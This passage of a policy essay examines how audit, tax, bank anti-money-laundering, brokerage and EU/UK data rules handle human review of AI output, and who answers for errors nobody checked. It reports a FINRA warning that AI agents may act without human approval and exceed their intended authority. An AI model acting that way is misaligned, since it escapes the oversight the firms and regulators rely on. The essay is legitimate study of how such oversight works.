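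The PCAOB may weaken these requirements before firms have much experience with them. *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the new chair, Jim Logothetis, told staff to seek comments on QC 1000, including which provisions might be unnecessary. On 9 June 2026 the board proposed to rescind some of the quality-control requirements it adopted in 2024. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that the proposal would drop a requirement for the largest audit firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality-control systems. Dropping the outside expert would save money, but it would also remove someone who could question a firm's claims about its own AI.

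Logothetis, the PCAOB's chair, seems to favour AI within limits. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, September 2026) reports his view that AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger. His opinion doesn't bind auditors, but it suggests which proposals the PCAOB might consider.

George Botic, who was acting chair of the PCAOB until February 2026, encouraged comments on whether the growing use of AI calls for changes to audit standards. Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, reported on 1 October that the board had revised its standard-setting, research and rulemaking agendas. An AI project would not change an auditor's duties until the board adopted a new standard and the SEC approved it.

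### The named auditor in Britain

British law ties the audit opinion more visibly to an individual. When a company's auditor is a firm, the Companies Act 2006 requires the senior statutory auditor, the person in charge of the audit, to sign the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. This person must be eligible to act as an auditor, which rules out an AI system. The British standard on managing an audit requires them to review the documents on significant matters and judgments but lets other members of the team review the rest, so the signature doesn't mean that they have looked at every entry, or even at every page of the audit file.

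The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, takes the same approach to AI. In City AM's *AI will not replace auditors' judgment, says regulator chief*, the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, says he wants to regulate the people accountable for using and controlling algorithms, and that "our role is not to regulate algorithms". The FRC's guidance of June 2025 explains how auditors might document their use of AI and adds no new requirements. In a review published with it, the FRC found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. Firms that don't measure this have no track record to show a regulator, even if their tools are good.

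*Grant Thornton* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, relays a Financial Times report that KPMG used 100 AI agents in the audit of a company in Britain's FTSE 250 share index. The agents examined the accounts in parallel with human auditors. KPMG said that the agents' questions were sometimes better than its accountants', but a person had to step in when one agent failed to match a set of regulatory requirements to the company's documents. A single audit that KPMG judged for itself provides little evidence about accuracy. Current rules allow this use of AI, which raises few legal problems because people were still doing the audit.

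A firm that let the agents do nearly everything would be in a more doubtful position. David Gartside, head of digital technology at the British arm of Grant Thornton, a competing audit firm, warns that an auditor who takes over only at the last stage may be unable to spot a fundamental mistake made at the beginning. Such an auditor could still sign the report, but it is harder to say whether they had supervised the work, because an agent that identifies the wrong risks at the start can produce a file that is consistent but contains the wrong tests.

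The FRC also warned that auditors could threaten their independence if they used the agents' findings to advise the companies they audit. Better accuracy would not remove this risk, because an agent that correctly finds inefficient purchasing at a client still creates the temptation to give advice.

### Six duties for tax practitioners

The strictest official statement about reviewing AI output in these fields comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. On 24 June 2026 its Office of Professional Responsibility, which disciplines tax professionals, sent out Alert 2026-19, *Introductory Guidelines for Responsible AI Use in Federal Tax Practice*. Bramwell (2026), in *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals*, reprints it in full. The alert applies six duties to generative AI, mostly from Circular 230, the Treasury regulations for people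 who represent taxpayers before the IRS:

- **Due diligence:** review all AI-created documents thoroughly before they go to a client or the IRS, and verify the facts, citations and calculations.
- **Fees:** do not bill for hours that AI saved.
- **Competence:** understand how the AI system produces its output and where it tends to fail.
- **Firm procedures:** train staff, monitor the AI's accuracy, vet outside tools and document all of this.
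- **Written advice:** read the cases that the AI cites and confirm its forecasts, inputs and formulas. Relying on a system whose logic is opaque may be unreasonable.
- **Confidentiality:** put client data only into secure, approved systems.

The advice to treat AI-generated text as a draft appears only in a closing list of best practices. The passage on due diligence is stricter and says that practitioners "must" review everything and can't rely solely on AI.

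The alert makes almost no allowance for an AI system's track record. A system that makes an error in one return out of 1,000 gets the same review as one that makes errors in one out of ten. Suppose a review takes half an hour and costs $60, and an uncaught error costs $2,000. The alert still calls for reviewing the more accurate system's returns, even though a reviewer who caught every error would save an average of only $2 per return.

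For legal citations, a rule without exceptions is easier to defend, because looking up a case is quick and a fabricated one can ruin a filing. Western CPE, which sells courses to tax professionals, describes a federal appeals court's March 2026 decision in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. The court penalised two lawyers $15,000 each for a briefing that cited non-existent cases and misrepresented the record. The lawyers refused to say whether they had used AI, but the decision did not depend on it. The court quoted with approval a ruling that no filing should contain a citation that the lawyer has not personally read and verified, wherever it came from. The law therefore does require a person to check every citation, including those found by human research.

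### What legal force the alert has

Western CPE points out that the alert is guidance and makes no new law. Peck's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* likewise describes it as applying long-standing principles to a new technology. Circular 230 itself is binding, because a federal statute, reproduced in the Treasury Department's *Regulations Governing Practice before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014), lets the Treasury regulate people who represent others before it. The office can censure, suspend, disbar or fine practitioners who violate the circular.

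So a practitioner does not break a rule just by ignoring the alert. The office would have to show that leaving AI output unreviewed violated a duty in the circular, such as due diligence, and it can generally punish a lack of due diligence only if the lapse was willful. This requirement protects someone who accidentally overlooks a page, but it may not protect a firm whose written policy is to file AI-prepared returns unread because the software has an excellent record. Such a policy is deliberate, and after the alert the firm could hardly claim that it didn't know how the office interprets the duty.

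The circular gives practitioners more leeway when the work comes from a person. Under section 10.22, reproduced in FindLaw's *Diligence as to accuracy*, a practitioner who relies on "the work product of another person" is presumed to have exercised due diligence if the practitioner took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. The Tax Adviser's *What diligence means in today's tax practice* explains that this basically lets practitioners rely on their employees. A partner can therefore accept the work of a senior accountant with a good ten-year record without redoing it. The partner gets no such presumption for an AI system that makes fewer mistakes, because software isn't a person.

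The fact that a software vendor is a company, and therefore a person in law, may not justify a practitioner's reliance on its AI. A vendor usually supplies a tool and doesn't take on the return as its own work, and the alert's statement that nobody may rely solely on AI also weighs against the argument. The argument isn't absurd, since practitioners can rely on outside specialists whom they choose with care. But it is probably safer for a firm to have trained employees check the AI's output and for the partner to rely on those employees. This makes the review cheaper while still having a person do it.

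Whether a tax adviser should verify a figure also depends more on its source than on its accuracy. Under Circular 230, a practitioner may generally rely in good faith on information from a client, without verifying it, unless it looks wrong, inconsistent or incomplete. If the imaginary company's AI system codes the forklift repair and the company sends its tax adviser the year's total for repairs, the adviser can normally use that total. If the adviser's own AI system codes the same invoice, the alert tells the adviser to verify the result, even though the risk of error could be identical.

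### Preparers without a licence and taxpayers without a preparer

The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility's alert, *Drawing the Line* (2026), covers only practitioners subject to Circular 230, whom it lists as lawyers, certified public accountants, enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS), enrolled retirement plan agents and enrolled actuaries. A federal appeals court held in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that merely preparing tax returns, even for money, is not "practice" before the IRS, because the preparer doesn't represent the taxpayer. Preparers outside the listed professions are subject to the circular's duties only if they volunteer, for example by joining an IRS programme that lets them represent clients whose returns they prepared.

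The court's reasoning also makes it less clear than the alert implies that section 10.22 applies to a certified public accountant who only prepares returns. The section covers preparing returns, but the statute that authorizes it covers only representation. An accountant disciplined for filing an AI-prepared return without checking it could argue that the IRS had exceeded its authority.

The tax code requires all paid preparers, including those without a licence, to sign the return, and it penalises positions that have no reasonable basis. For a few benefits, including the child tax credit, preparers must also ask the client questions and record the answers. But none of these rules requires them to review what an AI system produced, so unlicensed preparers, who have the least training, have the fewest duties to check it.

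The IRS can't easily close this gap. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Treasury, IRS Withdraw Tax Return Preparer Oversight Proposal* (2025), the IRS withdrew a 2012 plan to set minimum qualifications for preparers because of *Loving*. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that the IRS plans to merge the Office of Professional Responsibility with the office that issues preparers' identification numbers. The merger would not extend Circular 230 to the preparers whom the court excluded.

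Taxpayers who use software and no preparer have the most freedom. They sign under penalties of perjury, declaring that they have examined the return and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. No professional has to review it. A taxpayer who does not understand depreciation may file the figure the software calculates, while an accountant who gets the same figure from generative AI should verify it, according to the alert.

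The law treats self-filers and practitioners differently because self-filers answer for their own returns, whereas clients pay practitioners for care that they can't judge. A practitioner's mistake can also spread across hundreds of returns. But the freedom of self-filers shows that American tax law has no general principle that a competent person must check a machine's work before the government relies on it. The IRS relies instead on the taxpayer's signature, reports from employers and banks, and later examination of some returns.

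### What a better track record could change

The last column of the table shows who would have to act to remove the person.

| Work | Must a person sign? | Must a person examine each item? | Who could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports under sections 302 and 906 | Yes, the chief executive and chief financial officer | No, they review the report but need not review the entries | Congress |
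| Annual assessment of controls under section 404 | Yes, as part of the signed annual report | No, management tests controls according to risk | Congress for the assessment, the SEC for how companies make it |
| Audit of a company that reports to the SEC | Yes, in the firm's name | No, but people review the team's work and a second auditor reviews the main judgments | The PCAOB with SEC approval, and Congress for the second approval |
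| British company audit | Yes, the senior statutory auditor in their own name | No, the partner reviews significant matters | Parliament for the signature, the FRC for the review |
| Tax work by a practitioner using generative AI | Yes, on a return prepared for pay | Nearly, since the alert covers every AI-created document and the facts, citations and calculations in it | The IRS for the alert, the Treasury for Circular 230 |
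| Return by a paid preparer outside Circular 230 | Yes | No, apart from required questions about certain tax benefits | Congress |
| Return by a taxpayer using software | Yes, under penalties of perjury | The taxpayer declares having examined the return, but no professional has to | Congress for the perjury declaration, the IRS for its wording |

Where the answer in the third column is no, a better track record can already reduce review. Management can cite it when assessing controls under section 404. Auditors can use it when deciding how much to test, and in some cases they can rely on an earlier year's test of an automated control. Most American companies use COSO's framework for the section 404 assessment, so a company that relies on the AI in COSO's sense will need evidence that the AI works.

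To meet their legal duties, officers and auditors need to know whether the accounts could be materially wrong, so an upper limit on the total misstatement in dollars is more useful than an average accuracy of 99.9 percent across all entries. They also need to know whether a manager could make the software record a false entry. A system that made no errors on 30,000 honest invoices could still have a material weakness if the chief financial officer can change its instructions without anyone else's approval.

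However accurate an AI becomes, company officers must still certify the accounts unless Congress amends the Act. Software can't take their place because it can't go to prison, lose a licence or tell an audit committee what it knew. Companies have little to gain from changing the law, since two signatures a quarter take almost no work compared with checking 150,000 entries. In Britain, City AM reports that the government scrapped a wider audit reform bill in January 2026, though nobody had suggested that the bill would let software sign.

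In tax, the obvious rule to amend is the presumption for relying on "another person", which the Treasury could extend to software that a practitioner has selected, tested and monitored with reasonable care. The last set of proposed amendments, from December 2024, would instead have required practitioners to maintain technological competency, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS proposes new rules for tax professionals*. Understanding their tools better would help practitioners decide what to check, but a duty to be competent doesn't permit them to skip the check.

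The alert would be easier to change, because the IRS issued it without a new regulation and could revise it the same way. "Due diligence" can mean different amounts of review for different kinds of output. The IRS could keep the rule that a person reads every cited case, but let firms check only a random sample of figures copied from wage statements if they can document a low error rate on that task. In the alert, the IRS already tells firms to monitor their AI's accuracy, but it doesn't let them review less when the results are good.

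## What the law requires in bank compliance and automated decisions

American rules on money laundering give banks more freedom to automate than the IRS alert gives tax practitioners. They require a bank to run a sound compliance programme under a responsible officer, but mostly don't specify who or what must examine each suspicious-activity alert. European law focuses on the people affected by automated decisions. If software refuses someone a loan, that person is often entitled to have a human review the case, though not necessarily before the refusal.

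### Who decides to report a customer

The Bank Secrecy Act is the main American law against money laundering. The rules that implement it require a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" money laundering or an attempt to evade the reporting requirements. The bank must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose and that it can't reasonably explain. The rules place these duties on the bank as an institution and don't name a person who must make the decision.

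Regulators do assume in their guidance that a person will decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual for American bank examiners, describes a process in which investigators typically pass their findings to an individual or a committee with the authority to make the final decision. If the staff who know a customer think a report is unnecessary and the bank's Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) officer disagrees, the officer decides, according to Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda in *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?* (2021).

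The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on the bank's process rather than on individual decisions. If a bank followed its procedures and decided not to file, examiners shouldn't criticise it unless the failure to file was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This makes a track record hard to define, because two competent officers could disagree about the restaurant owner with the four cash deposits and both comply with the law. It also means examiners wouldn't necessarily criticise a bank if a well-tested AI system wrongly closed one alert.

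The regulations don't require a person to close each alert, but they don't expressly allow software to do it either. In October 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the banking regulators relaxed some expectations in published answers to common questions. According to FinCEN (2025), a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. After filing one, it doesn't have to conduct a separate review, "manual or otherwise", to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. It may rely on its ordinary monitoring instead, if that monitoring is reasonably designed to find such activity.

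ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes Christina Cornell-Pape, who was acting head of anti-money-laundering policy at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), on the splitting of cash deposits. She said that banks don't have to manually review information that their automated system hasn't flagged. Her remark doesn't settle whether an AI agent may dismiss an alert. A bank that tries this should probably keep a record of every closed alert, even though FinCEN doesn't require it, because without those records it can't draw a sample to find out how often the agent is wrong.

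### Reports that software may file by itself

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has allowed at least one kind of report to be filed without a person investigating first. A bank wanted to automate its reports on split cash deposits, known as structuring, using software that would raise the alert, fill in the form and write the narrative. In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the OCC concluded that its rules permitted this under the conditions the bank had described.

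Under that plan, the bank could file a report on the restaurant owner's four deposits of $9,500 without anyone there having read it. But an investigator would have to take over if the bank had reported him before, if he had also triggered a different kind of alert, or if he had recently wired money to a high-risk country. Another alert within 90 days of the report, or a law enforcement request for the underlying data, would also lead to a manual investigation. The bank would check a sample of the filed reports and correct any that left out important information.

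The OCC based this conclusion mainly on the wording of its regulation. The size and timing of cash deposits can alone give a bank reason to suspect structuring. For a transaction without an apparent lawful purpose, the bank must first examine the available facts and find no reasonable explanation, which takes more judgment. The OCC also thought automation was less prone to error on structuring than on other kinds of laundering. It set no maximum error rate, but it expected the bank to keep testing the process. It also warned that a system could violate its rules if it materially failed to identify structuring.

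Under the letter, software may report a customer but not clear one. If the restaurant had catered a festival, an automated report would waste an official's time and put an innocent man in a government database. If software closed an alert on a real launderer, he could continue for years. The letter also left open whether automated reports get the same protection from lawsuits as other reports, and whether they comply with FinCEN's rules.

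FinCEN later stated that its answer on structuring should not be read to conflict with the letter, but in that answer it also explained that deposits near $10,000 are not by themselves enough to require a report. A bank that automates these filings could therefore send the government many reports that the law doesn't require. This would be cheap for the bank, but it could make the useful reports harder to find.

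### FinCEN's proposed rule

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would require compliance programmes to have risk-based policies and controls, independent testing, staff training and a named compliance officer based in the United States. The officer would have to be accessible to regulators and run the programme day to day. FinCEN also says the officer needs to be qualified, have real authority and not have too many other duties. Staff abroad could still do some of the work.

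A bank must keep this officer however accurate its AI becomes. Since 2021, the Bank Secrecy Act has required that people in the United States take responsibility for the programme and maintain it. The proposal doesn't require the officer to examine every alert, which one person couldn't do at a large bank. As with a chief executive's certification of the accounts, a named person answers for a process that other people or software carry out.

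The independent testers would be best placed to find out whether an AI system works. FinCEN wants them to judge by objective criteria whether the programme is effective, and they generally can't report to the compliance officer. A test run by the people who set up the AI system wouldn't be independent. FinCEN doesn't propose a sample size or a minimum detection rate, so a bank could meet the requirement with a much weaker test than the random checks of cleared alerts described earlier.

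The proposal would also change enforcement for banks. FinCEN generally wouldn't punish a bank that had properly set up its programme unless the bank then significantly or systematically failed to carry it out. In deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider the bank's effective use of AI, but only as part of innovative work with "demonstrable outputs" that show the programme is effective. A bank would therefore have a stronger case against enforcement if it could show that its AI system found more real laundering than its analysts did.

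Banks cannot rely on the proposal yet. Comments closed on 9 June 2026, and WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), dated 30 November, still describes it as a proposed rule. The other federal banking regulators have proposed matching changes, though the Federal Reserve did so only in July. According to K2 Integrity (2026), the rules would take effect 12 months after the regulators issue the final versions.

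### A penalty for what the software ignored

Banks remain responsible for what their software misses even under a lighter approach to enforcement, as a recent case shows. On 13 October 2026, FinCEN and two other agencies announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank had configured its monitoring system badly, and its own tests had repeatedly revealed the problem. The tests included transactions that scored too low to raise an alert, and found that some of them should have been reported.

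In 2021 the bank adjusted the system, lowering its risk weights overall, and presented the change as a reduction in case load. When it eventually lowered its alert thresholds, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and to need about 750 more staff. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. For most of the period, the bank had no objective limit on how many suspicious transactions the system could miss.

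Closer human review of the alerts wouldn't have helped, because these transactions never raised one. The case is a reason to demand that banks measure what their systems miss and act on the results, which an advocate of automation could accept. It also shows the weakness of leaving this to the banks, since the people who receive an unwelcome test result may also have to pay for the extra investigators.

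### Guidance on models that leaves out the newest AI

American regulators have had guidance on testing banks' models since 2011. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. SR 26-2 also replaced a 2021 statement about the models banks use to detect money laundering. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

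SR 26-2 covers a machine-learning system that scores payments for suspicious patterns. It doesn't cover a fixed rule that raises an alert on any cash deposit between $9,000 and $10,000, because such a rule isn't based on statistical theory. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover a language model that drafts a suspicious activity report or an agent that closes alerts, although these systems come closest to replacing a human analyst.

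For models covered by its guidance, the Federal Reserve recommends that banks generally validate a model before its first use, compare its output with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. It also recommends that independent experts with enough influence to force a change challenge the model throughout its life. These experts are humans on the loop because they examine the model rather than each output. The regulators also point out that a sound model with accurate output can still be high-risk if misused. For example, a bank might apply a system with an excellent record on domestic payments to foreign ones.

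The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a poorly managed model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The same general duties apply to generative and agentic AI, but the regulators let each bank choose appropriate controls for it. If a bank let an untested agent close 10,000 alerts a month, it wouldn't be breaking SR 26-2, but it would struggle to show that its compliance programme is reasonably designed, as the Bank Secrecy Act rules require.

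The regulators have also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request will gather comments but create no duties. FinCEN says in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that it shares the industry's concerns about applying model-risk principles to anti-money-laundering programmes. Those concerns are partly about cost, and some validation is surely excessive paperwork. But whether or not regulators call it model-risk management, banks that want to replace analysts with AI agents will need to test the agents more for mistakes.

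### Sanctions and liability without fault

A bank that processes a payment for someone on an American sanctions list can face a civil penalty even if it was careful and didn't know. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces these rules. It doesn't require a person to clear each possible match, but an accurate AI system is no defence if a prohibited payment gets through.

Apple hosted apps from a Slovenian company on the sanctions list because its screening software failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. Apple reported the violations itself and agreed in 2019 to pay about $467,000. A person comparing the two names would almost certainly have seen the match, but the software produced no alert for anyone to review.

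OFAC considers the quality of a company's compliance programme when it sets a penalty, so evidence of careful testing can reduce the amount. In 2025 the maximum under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If a missed match costs $377,700 and a $10 review catches 60 percent of the matches that the AI wrongly cleared, review saves more than it costs when the AI wrongly clears more than about one alert in 22,700. This calculation ignores cases where reviewers wrongly override the AI.

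That threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because nearly all alerts concern innocent people with similar names. If one alert in 10,000 is a real match and the AI recognises 98 percent of those, it wrongly clears only one alert in 500,000. On these invented figures, having a person review every cleared alert would cost far more than it saved in penalties. A bank might still want the review, because a payment to a weapons programme does harm beyond the bank's penalty.

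The 98 percent is hard to prove because a bank sees few real matches. But the sanctions list is public, so the bank can plant altered versions of listed names in its customer records and count how many the AI clears. This makes sanctions screening much easier to test than money laundering detection.

### Brokers and their AI agents

Brokerage firms have a more explicit duty to involve a person. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, requires each firm to supervise its staff and to have a registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified for the role, review its securities transactions. The rule allows a risk-based system, so the principal doesn't have to examine every trade in detail if the system identifies the trades most likely to break the rules.

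FINRA also addresses rubber-stamping. When a firm reviews its employees' letters and emails, its records must identify the reviewer and the message, and merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. Few of the other rules on human review come as close to requiring evidence that the reviewer did the work.

FINRA reminded firms in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its December 2025 oversight report, it warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their intended authority and take many steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, and that they track and restrict what agents do. These suggestions don't create a new duty to approve each action.

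As in an audit, an agent's work presumably counts as the work of the employee who uses it, so the firm has to supervise that employee and show that its controls over the software are reasonable. Good test results could justify reviewing fewer of the agent's trades, but the agent couldn't serve as a principal unless FINRA changed its rules with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

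### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The credit category covers only natural persons, so it excludes systems that assess a company's credit.

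The credit category makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Money laundering isn't the same as fraud, but a bank shouldn't normally need the exception for software that only looks for laundering, because that software doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness. A bank would have more difficulty if it used one system both to look for suspicious payments and to decide who may borrow.

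Ordinary bookkeeping is not on the Act's high-risk list, so software that codes the forklift invoice or reconciles a bank account needs no human overseer under the Act, however often it makes mistakes. But a company's expense software could become high-risk if the company used it to judge employees, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under a separate article, the company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

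Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is certain biometric identification systems, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank could therefore have a person monitor its credit-scoring system without approving each score. The Act ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a good track record could justify lighter monitoring. It can't justify removing the overseer, because the Act requires human oversight in addition to accuracy, which a separate article covers.

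These duties start later than the Act originally provided. Those for the listed uses, including credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The delay does not change existing European data protection rules.

### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Refusing someone a loan usually qualifies, but posting a supplier company's invoice doesn't, because the article doesn't protect companies.

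A bank may still automate such a decision if a contract with the customer makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, the customer must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If software refuses 2,000 of 10,000 loan applicants and 100 of them object, a person has to examine only those 100 cases.

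American law doesn't give a refused borrower a similar right. A lender may let software refuse a loan by itself, but the lender must not discriminate and must give the main reasons for the refusal, either with the notice or if the applicant asks. An explanation helps the applicant find a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will correct it.

Companies can't always avoid Article 22 by adding an employee at the end of the process. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. European data protection authorities also advise that human review counts only if the reviewer has the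 authority and competence to change the result.

It can be hard to prove that a reviewer makes a difference. If a reviewer follows the software in 99 percent of cases, either the reviewer is rubber-stamping or the software is very good. Planted errors could help to tell these apart, since a reviewer who approves obviously wrong refusals isn't reviewing them. Tests that measure how many planted errors reviewers catch could therefore also provide evidence that human involvement is meaningful.

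Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can make most automated decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. This change took effect in February 2026. Companies must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. A British lender therefore still needs people to handle challenges, but it has more freedom to let software make the initial decision.

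### A bank that defended its system by results

A dispute between Bunq, an online bank in Amsterdam, and the Dutch central bank tested how far a bank can choose its own methods for checking new customers. Bunq asked them relatively little about why they wanted an account and relied instead on data analysis and automated monitoring of how they used it. The central bank considered this inadequate.

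In October 2022 the Dutch tribunal that hears such appeals ruled largely for bunq on this question. It found that the law required the bank to understand the purpose of its relationship with a customer but didn't prescribe how, and that the central bank hadn't shown that bunq's approach failed to do this. Bunq lost on some other points, including its checks on where politically prominent customers got their money.

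The bunq case suggests that a regulator who objects to an automated method under a flexible law may have to show why the result is inadequate. People sometimes cite it as proof that AI may replace human checks, but the tribunal didn't find that bunq's system was more accurate than human analysts. In 2025 the central bank fined bunq €2.6 million for failing to properly investigate signs of possible financial crime in 2021 and early 2022. Even a correct automated alert may achieve little if nobody follows it up well.

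The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will limit this freedom from 10 July 2027. Banks will be able to use AI for compliance decisions, but they will need "meaningful human intervention" when they refuse a customer, end a relationship or change how closely they check someone. The customer will generally be able to ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, but these rights won't cover reports to the authorities. A bank could still let software pass ordinary payments, but it couldn't close accounts without human involvement just because the software's error rate was low.

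| Rule | Does it need a person? | At what point? | Could evidence change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US suspicious activity reports | Guidance assumes one, but the OCC has allowed some automated reports on structuring | Usually before filing | Yes, test results can support more automation if regulators agree |
| FinCEN's proposed programme rule | Yes, a compliance officer in the US and independent testers | When running and testing the programme, not at each alert | Not for the officer or the testing, though effective AI could count in a bank's favour |
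| SR 26-2 on bank models | It recommends independent experts, but not for generative or agentic AI, which it excludes | Before first use and during monitoring | Yes, the amount of testing depends on the model and its use |
| US sanctions | No specific requirement | The bank chooses | It can reduce a penalty but not remove liability |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes, a registered principal | In a risk-based review of transactions | Yes for how many trades to examine, no for who is responsible |
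| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk uses such as individuals' credit scores | While the system is in use | Yes for how closely to monitor, no for having an overseer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Before the decision, or afterwards on request under the contract and consent exceptions | No, accuracy is not an exception |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Yes, if the affected person asks | Usually after the decision | No, the right doesn't depend on the error rate |
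| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, from July 2027 | Yes, for refusing or dropping a customer or changing the level of checks | As part of that decision | No, accuracy is not an exception |

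## Who answers for an error nobody reviewed

Several of these laws keep a person involved however accurate the software is. The usual justification is that somebody has to answer for a mistake. This is a serious objection to ending review, but "answering for" a mistake can mean several things, most of which don't require anyone to have looked at the item beforehand.

Suppose the imaginary company's AI system wrongly classifies the $900 forklift bill as a duplicate, blocks payment and marks the supplier as a possible fraudster. Most of all, the supplier wants the company to pay the bill and clear his name. He also wants to know why the error happened, and may want whoever was careless to face some consequence.

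### What being answerable requires

An error can be compensated as long as the company can pay. The company owes the $900 whether a clerk or a program refused the bill. Having a reviewer adds little to the chance of compensation, because an accountant could not repay a $5 million transfer out of a salary.

Punishment makes sense only for someone who could have acted differently. A clerk who checks 400 entries a day has little more than a minute for each, and has far less control than the manager who bought the system, saw its test results and decided how much to review. Fining the company may not reach that manager. Bank of America's penalty, for example, came years after the bank adjusted its monitoring system, and its shareholders pay it even if the people who made the decision have left. Deterrence is therefore a good argument for having a named person sign for the system, as executives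 already do for a company's accounts, but a weak one for having somebody check each item.

An explanation depends more on records than on reviewers. Kenneth Paqvalén, the finance chief who wants a person to approve AI-prepared entries, told The Daily Upside that his colleagues should be able to trace any output back to the transaction and the accounting rule behind it. If the log shows that the software matched the forklift bill to an earlier one for the same amount, someone who never saw the bill can explain the refusal. Without a log, even the clerk who clicked "approve" three months ago probably can't explain it. Whoever is responsible for the system should explain why the company trusted the software.

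Correcting an error requires a person, but only after the error has happened. The supplier has to reach someone who can look at the work order, overrule the software and release the payment. Someone who didn't approve the original decision is probably better, since people don't like to admit their own mistakes. European data protection law gives many refused borrowers a right to this kind of help, but a supplier may have to rely on the contract and on persistence.

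A company could therefore meet the objection without reviewing every item. It would need enough money, a responsible person with real control, usable logs and staff who can reverse a decision. Those staff are the easiest of these to cut, because the people who need them are mostly outside the company.

### Blaming the nearest person

Requiring a reviewer can make accountability worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

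One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly by hand. One pilot pulled the plane's nose up when it needed to go down while another pushed it down, and the controls didn't show either of them what the other was doing. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots monitor more than they fly. American news reports focused more on the pilots' failure than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace on this type of plane.

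American aviation rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although software controls most of the flight. Elish also cites the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators in 1979 shut off pumps that the reactor needed, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. An accounting reviewer who sees the AI's summary but not the invoice similarly can't check the summary against its source.

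Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that the public heard about it only after months of investigation had found the manufacturer at fault. An approval button may leave a reviewer worse off than those technicians, because it records that the reviewer had a chance to stop the error.

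Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often blame goes to the wrong person. She also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way.

### The case for a named person

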